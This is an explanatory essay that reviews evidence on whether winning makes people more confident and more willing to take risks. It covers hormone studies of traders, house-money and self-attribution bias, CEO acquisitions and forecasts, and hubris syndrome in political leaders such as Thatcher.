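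One trader had a six-day winning streak in which his profits rose to twice their usual level and his testosterone rose by 76%. This is the closest the study came to showing the loop, but a streak of that length is not surprising. If each trader has an even chance of beating his average on any day, at least one of 17 will do so six days in a row in about 42% of eight-day periods.

Coates and Herbert found that cortisol, a stress hormone, rose with the variance of a trader's results, which accounted for 47% of the variation in cortisol, and with the volatility of the German bond market, which accounted for 86%. They had also expected losses to raise cortisol, but found no large effect. Coates and Gurnell (2017), in *Combining field work and laboratory work in the study of financial risk-taking*, suggest that the firm's risk controls may have prevented losses large enough to do so.

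The 86% figure is less impressive than it looks. It compares daily averages, and its p-value of 0.001 is what a figure that high would give with eight data points. Cortisol rose by 68% over the eight days, so anything else that rose over the same period would also have correlated with it.

### From a trading floor to a bubble

Coates and Gurnell set out Coates's larger theory in full. According to this theory, traders in a rising market make unusually large profits, which raise their testosterone. The hormone makes them more confident, so they place larger bets, which at first bring still larger profits. Eventually, their testosterone passes the level at which it helps. They then accept worse and worse odds, and their buying turns the rising market into a bubble. In the end, they lose more than they made during the streak.

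The London study did not test most of these steps. It took place during an unusually calm period rather than a bubble, and it did not manipulate anyone's hormones. Neuroanthropology's *Testosterone and cortisol explain market behaviour?* (2008) objected to the suggestion that hormones cause market behavior, and noted that the researchers seemed to disagree about whether testosterone had caused the profits. Coates and Gurnell speculate that too much testosterone harms performance, based mainly on animals that fight too often or stray into the open.

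The theory also describes a different feedback loop from the one in animal contests. When two fish fight, one loses, but in a rising market everyone who holds the asset can win at once. The feedback is positive at first, but the traders' own recklessness eventually makes it strongly negative and ends the streak, even if they never meet a stronger rival.

Coates and Gurnell expected cortisol to have the opposite effect in a crash, making traders too cautious, and they helped test this. Volunteers took hydrocortisone tablets for eight days, which raised their cortisol by 69%, almost exactly the rise among the London traders. Their aversion to risk increased by 44%, though a single dose had no detectable effect after 90 minutes. This is evidence that a hormone can change people's attitude to risk, but the experiment did not test testosterone, the hormone associated with winning streaks.

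### Giving men testosterone

Two early experiments supported the theory. In one, reported in *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets* (2015), Cueva, Roberts and colleagues gave 41 young men testosterone gel on one occasion and a placebo on another. With testosterone, the men invested 46% more in the more volatile stocks, apparently because they were more optimistic about future prices. The evidence was weak (p = 0.046). In a separate market experiment with 142 people, natural testosterone levels did not significantly predict how much men or women traded or how unstable prices became.

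Nadler, Jiao and colleagues (2018) tested the theory more directly in *The Bull of Wall Street* by creating bubbles in the laboratory. They divided 140 men among 17 small markets and gave everyone in the same market the same treatment, either testosterone or a placebo. The men traded shares that had an equal chance of paying nothing or 18 cents in each of 12 periods, so a share's expected value was 12 × 9 = 108 cents at the start and fell by 9 cents after each period. The traders had a table of these values, so they had no good reason to pay more unless they expected someone else to pay even more.

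Bubbles were 114% larger in the testosterone markets because the men bid higher prices, not because they traded more often. But traders in the same market react to one another's bids, so the comparison is effectively between ten markets and seven. Testosterone raised the standard measure of bubble size by 0.34, and two rounds of practice lowered it by 0.30.

Larger experiments have not found such effects on individual choices. *Does a single dose of testosterone increase willingness to compete* (Nadler, Wibral and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials, one with 91 men in Germany and one with 242 in California. The men chose between safe and risky rewards, judged their own performance and decided whether to enter competitions. Testosterone had no statistically significant effect on risk-taking, confidence or willingness to compete.

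*Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial. The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 men to receive a nasal gel containing either testosterone or a placebo. The testosterone dose normally raises blood testosterone by 60% to 80%. Half an hour later, the men began a series of tasks involving real money. The researchers had specified nine main hypotheses about risk, losses, competition, trust, fairness and generosity before they looked at the data.

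The trial found no effect of testosterone on any of the nine outcomes, with p-values from 0.21 to 0.78. Men given testosterone were 1.9 percentage points more likely than men given placebo to choose a competitive payment scheme, with a margin of error from 4.1 points less likely to 7.9 points more likely. The trial gives strong evidence against any effect on risk aversion larger than about 0.26 standard deviations. Even with an effect that large, a randomly chosen man on testosterone would take more risk than one on placebo only about 57% of the time.

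The dose raised testosterone by about as much as the London trader's six-day streak did. An ordinary win raises it much less, by about 8% on average in the contests described earlier. If the effect on risk-taking is proportional to the rise in testosterone, one win could add at most about 0.03 standard deviations through this route (0.26 × 8/70).

*No relationship between testosterone and risk aversion* (Sánchez Rodríguez, Bailo and colleagues, 2026) combined 94 effect sizes from 52 studies covering 17,340 people. The average correlation between testosterone and risk-taking was −0.002, with a margin of error from −0.043 to 0.039. Lottery tasks showed a small positive correlation of 0.09, but the overall differences between types of task were not significant. An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *A Bayesian Modeling Approach to Examine the Role of Testosterone Administration*, found a small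 positive correlation between natural testosterone levels and risk-taking.

Most of the evidence in the 2026 meta-analysis does not bear directly on winning. Of its 94 effect sizes, 51 used the relative lengths of people's fingers, a disputed indicator of testosterone exposure before birth. Making money as an adult does not change this measure. Only seven effect sizes came from giving people testosterone, and only two from trading simulations. The average effect size was much the same when Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues left out the finger measurements.

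### What the trials leave open

In the trial of 1,000 men, participants did not learn their earnings until the end. This prevented the result of one task from affecting the next, but it also meant the trial could not test how men behave after a win. The full winner effect in California mice required both victories and testosterone pulses, so testosterone might also have a stronger effect in people when it follows a success.

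To test this, researchers would have to measure how testosterone changes after real wins and then how much risk people take. Only one of the 94 effect sizes in the meta-analysis used such a change, and it was not significant. Sánchez Rodríguez and colleagues mention other studies in which changes during competition predicted later behavior better than resting levels did, but these were too few and too different to combine.

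A long bull market could also expose traders to high testosterone for months. Coates and colleagues proposed that a brief rise may improve performance while a lasting one leads to irrational choices, and a single dose does not test the second, more dangerous effect. The hydrocortisone experiment is a reason to take the difference between brief and lasting exposure seriously, because eight days of tablets had an effect that a single dose did not.

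Lieberman, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of longer exposure, reported in *Effects of testosterone enanthate on aggression, risk-taking, competition, mood*. They gave 24 men four weekly injections of testosterone and 26 men a placebo, and found no consistent effect on risk-taking, aggression or competition. But the men were also exercising hard on much too little food, which lowers testosterone, and the injections were meant to keep their levels near normal. The trial therefore provides little evidence about men whose testosterone stays unusually high.

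In one gambling task from a 28-day trial, testosterone seemed to make men more careful. PsyPost's *Testosterone enhances men’s sensitivity to the negative outcomes of risky choices* reports that men given testosterone were no more inclined to gamble overall, but were more likely than other men to take the safe option after a risky choice turned out badly. If traders respond the same way, testosterone could help end a streak of risky bets after the first serious loss.

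Defenders of the theory can also object that laboratory stakes are too small. Coates and Gurnell point out that experiments rarely pay more than a few hundred dollars, whereas a bubble can bring young traders more money than they have ever had. This difference may well matter, but it isn't evidence for the theory, and it makes the theory harder to test.

### How winning could raise risk without hormones

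Even if testosterone has no effect on risk-taking, winning might still make traders bolder. One possible reason is the house-money effect, in which people take more risk with money they have recently won. The name comes from gamblers who feel they are playing with the casino's money. Losing part of a recent gain may feel like winning less, and so be less painful than losing savings.

Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson described how earlier wins and losses affect risk-taking in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990). In one problem, people who had just won $30 could accept or refuse an even chance of winning or losing $9, and about 70% accepted. Only about 40% accepted the same bet when they had just lost $30. But after a loss, most people took a risk if it offered a chance to win back the whole $30. A loss can therefore make people more or less cautious, depending on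 whether the next bet gives them a chance to break even.

Traders may also learn about their skill from their returns, as animals learn about their fighting ability from fights under the self-assessment hypothesis. They may become overconfident if they credit their skill for gains that came from a rising market. Ten profitable trades during one boom are much weaker evidence of skill than ten in unrelated markets, because a single rise in prices may explain them all.

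The two explanations can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a trader has £100,000 and makes bets that either double the stake or lose it. A house-money trader stakes £10,000 plus half of all winnings so far. A learning trader starts as if they had already won 11 bets and lost 9. They estimate the chance of winning, p, from this record and stake a share 2p − 1 of their capital. For bets like these, that share makes capital grow fastest in the long run if p is correct. The table shows the share of capital at stake after an unbroken run of wins.

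| Wins so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged attitude to risk | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| House money | 10% | 14% | 18% | 23% | 33% | 47% |
| Learning from results | 10% | 14% | 18% | 22% | 28% | 40% |

In both cases, the share at stake rises with every win, but the increases shrink later in the streak. The house-money trader can never stake more than 50%, whereas the learning trader would eventually stake almost everything. A trader whose attitude to risk has not changed also makes larger bets after winning, because 10% of a larger sum is more money. Researchers therefore need to measure bets as a share of the trader's capital, as well as their size.

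A gift of money would distinguish the house-money explanation from the learning explanation. Traders influenced by house money might treat the gift like winnings and take more risk, but traders who learn from their wins would have no new evidence of success. The effects might also last for different lengths of time. If people treat yesterday's gains as their own savings each morning, the house-money effect has a setpoint and risk returns to 10% overnight, whereas learning would carry over to the next day.

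A good mood could enlarge bubbles about as much as testosterone does in the same kind of market. The paper on the 2018 market experiment cites work by Yaron Lahav and Shireen Meer in which putting traders in a good mood made bubbles about twice as large as in a neutral mood. A winning streak could plausibly improve a trader's mood, but the good mood in Lahav and Meer's work did not come from winning.

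### Risk after gains and losses

Records of real trading do not consistently show that gains increase risk-taking. Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway, in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (2005), studied professional traders at the Chicago Board of Trade who were trading their own money. Traders who had lost money in the morning were about 16% more likely to take above-average risks in the afternoon than those who had made money. The house-money effect and the testosterone theory predict the opposite, but the result is consistent with traders wanting to break even before the day ends.

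In *Prior Consequences and Subsequent Risk Taking* (2010), Yu-Jane Liu and colleagues found the reverse in Taiwan, where professional traders in stock-index options took more risk in the afternoon after a profitable morning. The two markets differ in their rules, products and traders, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflicting results. Studies that Coates and Gurnell cite suggest that investors became more cautious after the much larger losses of the 2008 financial crisis.

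The Chicago and Taiwan studies compare one morning with one afternoon. Even where gains increased risk-taking, the results cannot show whether a second or third profitable day would increase it further or leave it unchanged.

Juemin Xu and Nigel Harvey, in *Carry on winning* (2014), analyzed 565,915 sports bets by 776 online gamblers, including streaks of up to six wins or losses. The gamblers' chance of winning the next bet rose from just under half to about three-quarters over a long winning streak. They were choosing safer bets after they won, so the rise is not good evidence of a strong winner effect. After losses they chose riskier bets, and so they lost more often.

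These gamblers chose safer odds as their winning streaks grew, and Xu and Harvey concluded that they expected their luck to turn. Cautious gamblers are also more likely to reach a sixth win, which may explain part of this pattern. Safer odds don't always mean less risk, because a large bet on a favorite can put more money at risk than a small bet on an outsider.

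## How success makes executives overconfident

Many people credit successes to their own skill and blame failures on luck or other people, which psychologists call self-attribution bias. An executive with this bias could grow more confident on a mixed or even mediocre record, because successes would raise their confidence more than failures lowered it.

Meng Wang analyzed 15,434 shareholder reports from 1,969 investment funds between 2006 and 2018. On average, 59% of the explanations for good results were internal, such as the managers' own skill, compared with 17% of those for bad results, according to The Evidence-Based Investor. Funds that were more inclined to credit themselves for good results and blame outside factors for bad ones took more risk and traded more in the next reporting period, according to Morningstar's *Does Overconfidence Explain Poor Active Performance*.

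But managers write these reports for their investors, so they have a reason to claim more credit than they think they deserve. People can also claim less credit in public than they think they deserve. London Business School's *Leaders, don't push your luck* describes research in which highly accomplished people often attributed their success to luck, especially in public. Researchers therefore need better evidence of what executives believe than their public statements.

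### A learning rule that favors success

Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean expressed self-attribution bias as a mathematical rule in *Learning to Be Overconfident* (2001). Traders in their model start out not knowing how skilled they are and learn it from their results, but they give successes extra weight.

Suppose that skilled people succeed 70% of the time and unskilled people 50%, and that a person starts with even odds of being skilled. Each result then changes the odds:

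after a success: new odds = old odds × γ × 0.7/0.5

after a failure: new odds = old odds × 0.3/0.5

Here γ is the extra weight on success, and a fair learner has a γ of 1. After one success and one failure, the fair learner's odds are 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, which is a probability of 46%. Someone who counts success double has odds of 2 × 1.4 × 0.6 = 1.68, or 63%. The same record has left one person thinking they are probably unskilled and the other thinking they are probably skilled. (Doubling the odds is a stronger bias than counting one success as two, which would give 54%.)

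The gap widens with experience. The table tracks an unskilled person's belief that they are skilled when exactly half of their attempts succeed.

| Extra weight on success (γ) | After 2 attempts | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 46% | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 48% | 31% | 2% |
| 1.3 | 52% | 71% | 99% |
| 2 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The threshold is the weight γ at which one success and one failure cancel out, which happens when γ × 1.4 × 0.6 = 1, so γ is about 1.19. An unskilled person below the threshold eventually learns that they are unskilled, while above it their belief in their own skill keeps rising despite occasional setbacks. A person with this much bias can gain confidence while failing half the time, whereas an animal has to win to get a winner effect.

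The threshold also depends on how much skill matters. If skilled people succeeded 90% of the time, an unskilled person would stay deceived only if γ were above 2.78. If they succeeded only 55% of the time, a γ of about 1.01 would be enough. Self-attribution bias should therefore mislead people most in work where luck largely decides the results.

In this example, a person who is certain of being skilled still expects to succeed only 70% of the time, and further successes cannot raise that figure. Gervais and Odean also found that traders' overconfidence typically grows early in their careers and then shrinks as they learn from experience how good they are.

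Success can be a good reason to become more confident. Suppose half of all people are skilled, and 84% of those who succeed five times in a row are skilled. Someone with that streak would be right to put their own chance of being skilled at 84%. To show overconfidence, researchers have to show that people become more confident than their record justifies.

### Do people give success extra weight?

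Coin tosses are a good test because they involve no skill. Russell Roberts, Reid Hastie and Alexander Todorov ran experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, 1,000 people predicted five tosses and then estimated how many of the next 20 they would get right. Those who had guessed well expected to get more right than those who had guessed badly. In another experiment, lucky guessers then made riskier bets.

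Chicago Booth's *Lucky Break*, however, reports that bad luck lowered people's expectations more than good luck raised them. This asymmetry is the opposite of the one in the Gervais–Odean model and would correspond to a γ below 1. If γ fell below about 0.89, even a skilled person who succeeded 70% of the time would gradually lose faith in their skill. But a coin toss matters little to most people's self-esteem, so executives may respond differently to results that reflect on them.

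Successful people could also become overconfident by underestimating luck, even if they don't give their successes more weight than their failures. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, found that people underestimate the role of chance in both success and failure. Lucky people would then overrate themselves, and unlucky people would underrate themselves.

People may also weigh each result fairly but count only some of them. *Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Odean and Smeets, 2026) tested this with 301 people who picked stocks in a simulated market. After each round, a computer sold one of each person's stocks. For a randomly chosen group, it sold stocks that had gained value, and for the others, stocks that had lost value. Everyone could also see the gains and losses on the stocks they still held.

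People who mostly sold at a gain gave themselves a 59% chance of finishing in the top half next time, compared with 47% for people who mostly sold at a loss, even though the two groups made almost the same profit and picked equally good stocks. In a second experiment, with 602 people, the group with gains also later bought more risky stocks, and was more likely to buy too many to maximize expected earnings.

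Real investors tend to sell stocks that have risen and keep those that have fallen, so most of the results they count are successes. Among 1,479 clients of a Dutch bank, those who had sold more stocks at a gain than at a loss rated their performance more highly, even after Gödker and colleagues adjusted for actual performance. Executives who complete successful projects and let failing ones drag on might overrate their performance in the same way, though neither experiment tested executives.

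People can also misremember their own record. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2023) studied about 230 store managers who competed for quarterly bonuses and learned their rank each time. Compared with what their past ranks predicted, 48% of the managers were overconfident about their next rank and 21% were underconfident. Experienced managers were about as overconfident as the rest. This doesn't fit a mild self-attribution bias, which experience should correct, but it could fit one strong enough to persist.

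Huffman and colleagues favor an explanation based on memory. Managers below the top performers often remembered their results as better than they were, and those who did were especially likely to be overconfident about the future. The top performers remembered their results accurately, but they had little room to exaggerate. Some managers in this company were therefore overconfident because of successes they remembered but never had.

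These managers also provide rare evidence of a link between overconfidence and how people treat subordinates. The overconfident ones tended to hire fewer assistant managers, and they gave employees less discretion in an experiment on delegation. Keeping decisions to oneself may be a step towards contempt for advice, but it is different from using threats or force.

### Forecasters after a good run

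Financial analysts make a useful test of overconfidence because those who trust their own judgment more will stray further from the consensus, the average forecast of other analysts. Gilles Hilary and Lior Menzly found in *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident* (2006) that analysts who had been more accurate than the median analyst over the previous four quarters tended to be less accurate in their next forecast and further from the consensus.

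Some of the loss of accuracy could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. In the learning example, people with five straight successes should succeed only about 67% of the time on their next attempt, because some of them were just lucky. But regression to the mean does not explain why the analysts moved away from the consensus.

An analyst who judged their own good record fairly might also move away from the consensus, but should do so only as far as it improves the forecast. Suppose the analyst's private information and the public information are equally reliable, and their errors are independent. The best forecast then gives each a weight of 50%, and giving the private information 80% makes the typical error about 17% larger. Forecasts that are both bolder and worse are therefore better evidence of overconfidence than forecasts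 that are only one or the other. Another possibility is that successful analysts gamble on unusual forecasts because one mistake will do little harm to their reputations.

Executives show a similar pattern when they forecast their own companies' earnings. Hilary and Hsu studied 5,768 such forecasts from 1994 to 2007 and found that after a series of accurate forecasts, a manager was more likely to issue a less accurate one. According to HKUST's *Overconfidence can put halt winning streaks* (2012), they think these managers rely too much on private information and too little on market prices and analysts' forecasts.

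### Chief executives who keep buying companies

Acquisitions may reveal overconfidence in chief executives (CEOs) because they are large decisions that often lose money for the buyer's shareholders. Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick (1997) studied 106 large acquisitions. Buyers paid a higher premium over the target's market value when their own companies had recently done well, when the press had praised their CEOs, and when the CEOs scored higher on a measure of self-importance. Hayward and Hambrick measured praise by counting favorable articles in the business press, according to *Toads and acquisitions* (2008).

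The relationship was stronger at companies whose boards had many insiders or whose CEO also chaired the board. This fits the idea that success makes CEOs overconfident and that a weak board lets their overconfidence affect decisions. But a successful company may also have more money to spend, and its CEO may have been self-important before the success.

In *Who Makes Acquisitions*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) inferred CEOs' beliefs from how CEOs handled their own stock options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price. Once the share price is well above the fixed price, a cautious CEO should usually cash in early, because the CEO's job and much of their wealth already depend on the company. Malmendier and Tate classified CEOs as overconfident if they had ever kept an option until its final year even though the shares were already worth at least 40% more than the fixed price.

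In 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, CEOs classed as overconfident because they kept their stock options instead of exercising them made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years (16%), compared with 343 of 3,249 (11%) for other CEOs. Share prices fell by an average of 0.90% over the three days around the overconfident CEOs' acquisition announcements, compared with 0.12% for the others. Inside information probably doesn't explain why the overconfident CEOs kept their options, because they typically lost money by doing so.

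The results are less informative about where the overconfidence came from. One of Malmendier and Tate's alternative measures included only CEOs who had held options on shares that had risen by at least 67%. Those who kept the options were still more likely to make acquisitions than those who cashed them in. So a large rise in the share price does not make every CEO equally overconfident.

The alternative measure also doesn't show when a CEO became overconfident. Wayne Huizenga, who ran the video rental chain Blockbuster, made four acquisitions in the three years before he met its definition of overconfidence and three in the five years afterward. He may have been just as confident all along. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022), a survey of the research, describes this kind of CEO overconfidence as persistent.

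In *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made* (2008), Matthew Billett and Yiming Qian tracked acquisitions by individual CEOs at publicly traded companies from 1980 to 2002. A CEO's first acquisition had almost no average effect on the buyer's market value, but later ones reduced it by an average of 1.5%, according to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*.

Billett and Qian found that CEOs whose earlier acquisitions had done well were more likely to make another, but the next one lost value despite their good record. CEOs also bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before first ones, which they would be unlikely to do if they knew the deals were bad and only wanted to run a larger company. The researchers concluded that success makes CEOs overconfident. In their view, an acquisition's success is probably due to chance, and CEOs mistake it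 for skill.

John Doukas and Dimitris Petmezas also found that buyers' shares did worse after a fifth or later deal within three years than after a first deal. They too attributed the decline to self-attribution bias.

### Other reasons for worse deals

Regression to the mean probably explains part of the decline after a successful first deal. But the average first deal broke even, so regression alone should bring later returns down to about zero, not to a 1.5% loss.

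CEOs might instead buy the best targets first, so that their later deals are worse even if their judgment is not. This could also explain gains falling to zero, but a CEO with good judgment should stop buying once the remaining deals would lose money. Something else must explain the losses, such as overconfidence, pressure to keep growing, or pay that rises with company size.

The change in the share price may also misstate a deal's value, because it reflects only what surprises investors. If they already expect a deal worth 3% of the company and the CEO announces one worth 1.5%, the share price should fall by about 1.5%, even though the deal creates value. *Revisiting Acquirer Returns* covers American deals from 1988 to 2017 and reports that public information can help predict a company's acquisitions up to five years ahead. Billett and Qian also found signs that investors anticipate later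 deals. But if investors expect bad deals, part of the loss is already in the share price, and a 1.5% fall understates the full loss.

A more serious problem is that CEOs who make many deals may differ from those who make only one. Suppose 80 cautious CEOs each make one deal that gains 0.5%, and 20 overconfident CEOs each make five deals that lose 1.5%. The 100 first deals gain an average of 0.1%, and the 80 later deals lose an average of 1.5%. These averages are close to Billett and Qian's, even though no CEO has changed. To rule out this explanation, researchers have to compare the first and later deals of the same CEOs.

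Selection could put many overconfident people in charge before they make any deals. Suppose a fifth of junior managers are overconfident, and at each of three promotions they are twice as likely as the others to advance. They would make up two-thirds of the people at the top, even if nobody's confidence changed.

Several findings make such selection plausible. *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* cites a survey in which CEOs were more optimistic and less risk-averse than the general population. *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted* (2022) describes experiments in which confident people were more willing to enter competitions. In one of them, higher confidence caused people to enter more often. A board that underestimates luck may also promote people for lucky results, in which case success would raise its opinion of a candidate whether or not it affected the candidate.

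Executives' existing overconfidence and the overconfidence they gain from success can also reinforce each other. Christian Schumacher, Steffen Keck and Wenjie Tang found that overconfident CEOs judge their companies' financial results too favorably and so are less likely to learn from them, according to CEO Monthly's *Toxic Confidence*. The Strategic Management Society's *Why Narcissistic CEOs Take Bigger Risks When Business Is Booming* describes research in which CEOs' personalities affected how they responded when business was good. Success may therefore most affect people who already thought highly of themselves.

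### Does the confidence bring more success?

The studies of acquisitions and forecasts mostly point to the opposite of a winner effect, because successful people make worse decisions next. They then get negative feedback, but their confidence can keep growing if they explain the failures away.

Confidence sometimes helps. According to strategy+business' *How a CEO's High-Octane Optimism Can Fuel Success*, Hilary, Hsu and Segal found that managers whose optimism followed good performance set higher goals and achieved them. The overconfident store managers performed no worse than the others. *When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) reports that overconfident CEOs can also earn more from acquisitions during merger waves, when many companies are buying at once. Those with earlier experience of large, related acquisitions moved even faster during a wave, which raised their returns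 further.

So overconfidence may help when speed or effort matters but hurt when a decision depends on weighing evidence. A CEO who succeeds during a merger wave would then be more confident in quieter times, even though that confidence is less justified.

### Separating acquired from prior overconfidence

To show that success makes executives overconfident, researchers would have to measure the same people's confidence before and after a success caused by luck. Acquisitions might provide such successes. If a CEO buys a mining company and the price of its metal then jumps, the deal does well for a reason the CEO did not control. CEOs with lucky and unlucky first deals should have been about equally confident beforehand, so any difference afterward would have come from how the deals turned out.

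CEOs' forecasts would be a better measure of confidence than the number of later deals, which can also rise because a lucky deal brings in money for the next one. The University of Surrey's *Measuring CEO overconfidence* describes comparing the operating synergies (gains from combining two companies) that a CEO predicts from a deal with those that follow. Researchers can do this for each deal, so it could reveal a change within one CEO's career. The method doesn't rely on stock options, so it would also work in countries such as South Africa, where de Vries, Viviers and Louw note that companies now use far fewer of them. But bad luck also makes a forecast look too optimistic, so researchers would need many deals to separate luck from overconfidence.

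The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Confidence before the first deal | After a lucky success | After an unlucky failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | Justified | Rises too much | Falls by a fair amount |
| Fair learning | Justified | Rises by a fair amount | Falls by a fair amount |
| Selection of confident people | Already too high | Stays too high | Stays too high |

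The experiments with coins and simulated stocks come closest to this design, because chance or the experimenter determined who did well. They show that undeserved success can raise confidence within minutes. The studies of CEOs cover years and involve far more money, but the CEOs' successes were not randomly assigned.

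## Hubris syndrome in long-serving leaders

Hubris syndrome includes overconfidence, recklessness and contempt for advice. In their 2009 article, David Owen and Jonathan Davidson, a psychiatrist at Duke University, covered the US presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years, about 18 of each. They worked from biographies and other published accounts and did not examine any of the leaders as patients, though Owen had known some of the British ones personally.

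### Fourteen behaviors

Russell (2011), in *Psychiatry and politicians*, lists the 14 behaviors that Owen and Davidson consider typical of hubris syndrome. Nine overlap with official criteria for personality disorders, and five are new.

| Where else the behavior counts | Behaviors |
|---|---|
| Narcissistic personality disorder (7) | Seeing the world as a place for self-glorification; acting mainly to improve one's image; undue concern with presentation; messianic talk; excessive self-confidence; open contempt for others; feeling accountable only to history or God |
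| Antisocial or histrionic personality disorder (2) | Losing contact with reality; incompetence through neglect of practical details |
| Nowhere else (5) | Treating oneself and the nation or organization as the same thing; using the royal "we"; unshakable belief that history or God will vindicate one; restlessness and impulsive acts; letting moral conviction override practicality, cost and outcome |

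A leader meets the criteria for hubris syndrome by showing at least three of the 14 symptoms, including at least one from the last row of the table. The leader must also have held substantial power for some time before the behavior appeared. Owen and Davidson exclude anyone with a history of major depression to keep the syndrome separate from bipolar disorder.

David Owen and Jonathan Davidson saw hubristic traits in seven presidents, but George W. Bush was the only definite American case, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The British cases were David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair. Lyndon Johnson illustrates the rule that excludes leaders with a history of mental illness. He could be coarse and volatile in office, but he had suffered from depression for much of his life, and a 2006 review of presidents'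 biographies concluded that he had features of bipolar disorder.

Russell objects that none of the 14 behaviors is necessary for the diagnosis. Four leaders could all qualify without having a single behavior in common. The threshold is also easy to reach. If a biographer had a 10% chance of finding evidence of each behavior in any leader's life, independently of the others, about 13% of leaders would reach the threshold by chance. At 20% per behavior, 47% would. Owen and Davidson diagnosed 5 of about 36 leaders, or 14%. They also required the behavior to have begun after the leader gained power, so these may be real cases, but the number of behaviors is weak evidence that they are.

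Even psychiatrists sympathetic to the idea of hubris syndrome can disagree about who had it. Russell preferred to judge leaders from the more distant past, and considered the cases of Lloyd George and Richard Nixon the most carefully argued, but Owen and Davidson did not class Nixon as a definite case.

### Margaret Thatcher and the criteria

Thatcher governed Britain from 1979 to 1990. When her first grandchild was born, she used the royal "we", announcing, "We have become a grandmother." She pressed ahead with the poll tax, a flat charge on adults to pay for local councils, although her chancellor, Nigel Lawson, had warned that it would be a disaster. This could count as letting moral conviction override practicality and cost. Her treatment of her deputy Geoffrey Howe, whose resignation in 1990 helped to force her from office, could count as contempt. She meets the threshold with these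 three behaviors, two of which are in the last row of the table.

In The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, Owen maintains that Margaret Thatcher was not always hubristic and says her associates noticed a change after several years. *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues, 2013), which Owen co-wrote, dates the first signs to the celebrations after Britain won the Falklands War in 1982. The signs then subsided, possibly because of the influence of her deputy, William Whitelaw, and returned more strongly after he resigned.

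But she may have been much the same all along. In August 1981, before the Falklands War, the head of her policy unit, John Hoskyns, and his colleagues warned her in a memorandum that she "broke every rule of good leadership" (Brown and James, 2025, *The Self-Magnification of British Leaders*). They also advised her to say "we" instead of "I" when she spoke about the government's achievements. Brown and James think she sometimes overlearned this lesson, and they give the grandmother remark, her most famous symptom, as the best-known example.

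The poll tax is also weaker evidence than it looks. Thatcher had ignored experts before, when 364 economists signed a public letter against her economic policy in March 1981. Her admirers call that resolve, because they think the policy worked. If ignoring experts counts as a symptom only when the experts turn out to be right, the diagnosis depends on how her policies turned out as well as on her personality.

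The memorandum suggests that colleagues' complaints about Thatcher began before her greatest successes. It cannot show what she was like before she took office, because she had already been prime minister for two years. The deeper divisions in her later cabinets may reflect a change in her, or simply eleven years of accumulated quarrels.

### Power, success or time?

Owen and Davidson describe hubris syndrome as a disorder of holding power, particularly power that has come with overwhelming success, lasted for years and met few constraints. But they say it can develop whether or not people judge the leadership a success. None of its 14 criteria requires an initial win or a greater chance of winning again, so it differs from a winner effect, which requires both.

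Selten gives success a larger role, since his definition covers people who have gained considerable power or achieved overwhelming success. He also doubts that royal families would be useful for studying whether the syndrome is inherited, because their members see power as natural rather than as an achievement to be proud of. If he is right, power may change people only when they feel they have earned it.

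The possible causes would produce the change at different times. A change caused by winning should appear after elections and wars, one caused by time in office should build up gradually, and one caused by weak constraint should follow the loss of a strong colleague or the arrival of a large majority. Thatcher first showed signs of hubris after a military victory, but they subsided even though she won a landslide the next year. Her later change followed both her third election victory, in June 1987, and Whitelaw's resignation seven months later, so its timing does not show which of the two mattered.

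John F. Kennedy's judgment, by contrast, seems to have improved in office. Russell says Kennedy was indecisive over the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961, but set up a special committee during the Cuban Missile Crisis 18 months later and followed its advice. Russell, like Owen, attributes the improvement to better medical care. In 1961, Kennedy's doctors were giving him amphetamines and high doses of steroids without proper coordination. Eighteen months may be too short for hubris syndrome to develop, but the case shows how much a leader's judgment can change for other reasons.

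Russell also suggests that the cause may be threat instead of success. He compares the syndrome to adjustment disorder, an excessive reaction to stressful events, and gives the September 11 attacks as an example. This fits Nixon fairly well. His mental state worsened during his last 18 months in office, as impeachment approached, and his defense secretary told military chiefs to check with him before carrying out the president's orders. Nixon's health was improving by early 1975, a few months after he resigned. Resigning had removed both his power and the threat of impeachment, so his recovery is consistent with either explanation.

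### Is it a disorder?

Hubris syndrome is not in either of the main diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD. In 2025, *Environmentally induced narcissism*, a Carlat Report podcast for psychiatrists, still described the syndrome's criteria as controversial.

Selten assessed the syndrome with a standard five-part method for validating a diagnosis, which requires a clear description, laboratory evidence, separation from other disorders, follow-up over time and family studies. He considers Owen and Davidson's description very good, but thinks some of their criteria combine several symptoms. He also notes that 12 of the 14 criteria refer to grandiosity. A leader could therefore qualify for the diagnosis by being self-important in three ways, without ever being reckless.

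In Selten's version of hubris syndrome, the leader's personality must have changed after they gained power or success. The change must have lasted at least three months, and no other disorder or illness can explain it. The leader must be grandiose and must also show impulsivity, irresponsibility, recklessness or a lack of planning, because Selten thinks arrogant people do little harm unless they also act rashly.

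His laboratory evidence comes from studies of leaders' speech, which he thinks support the royal "we" criterion. That criterion is on the older list but not on his new one, so the evidence supports the older list better.

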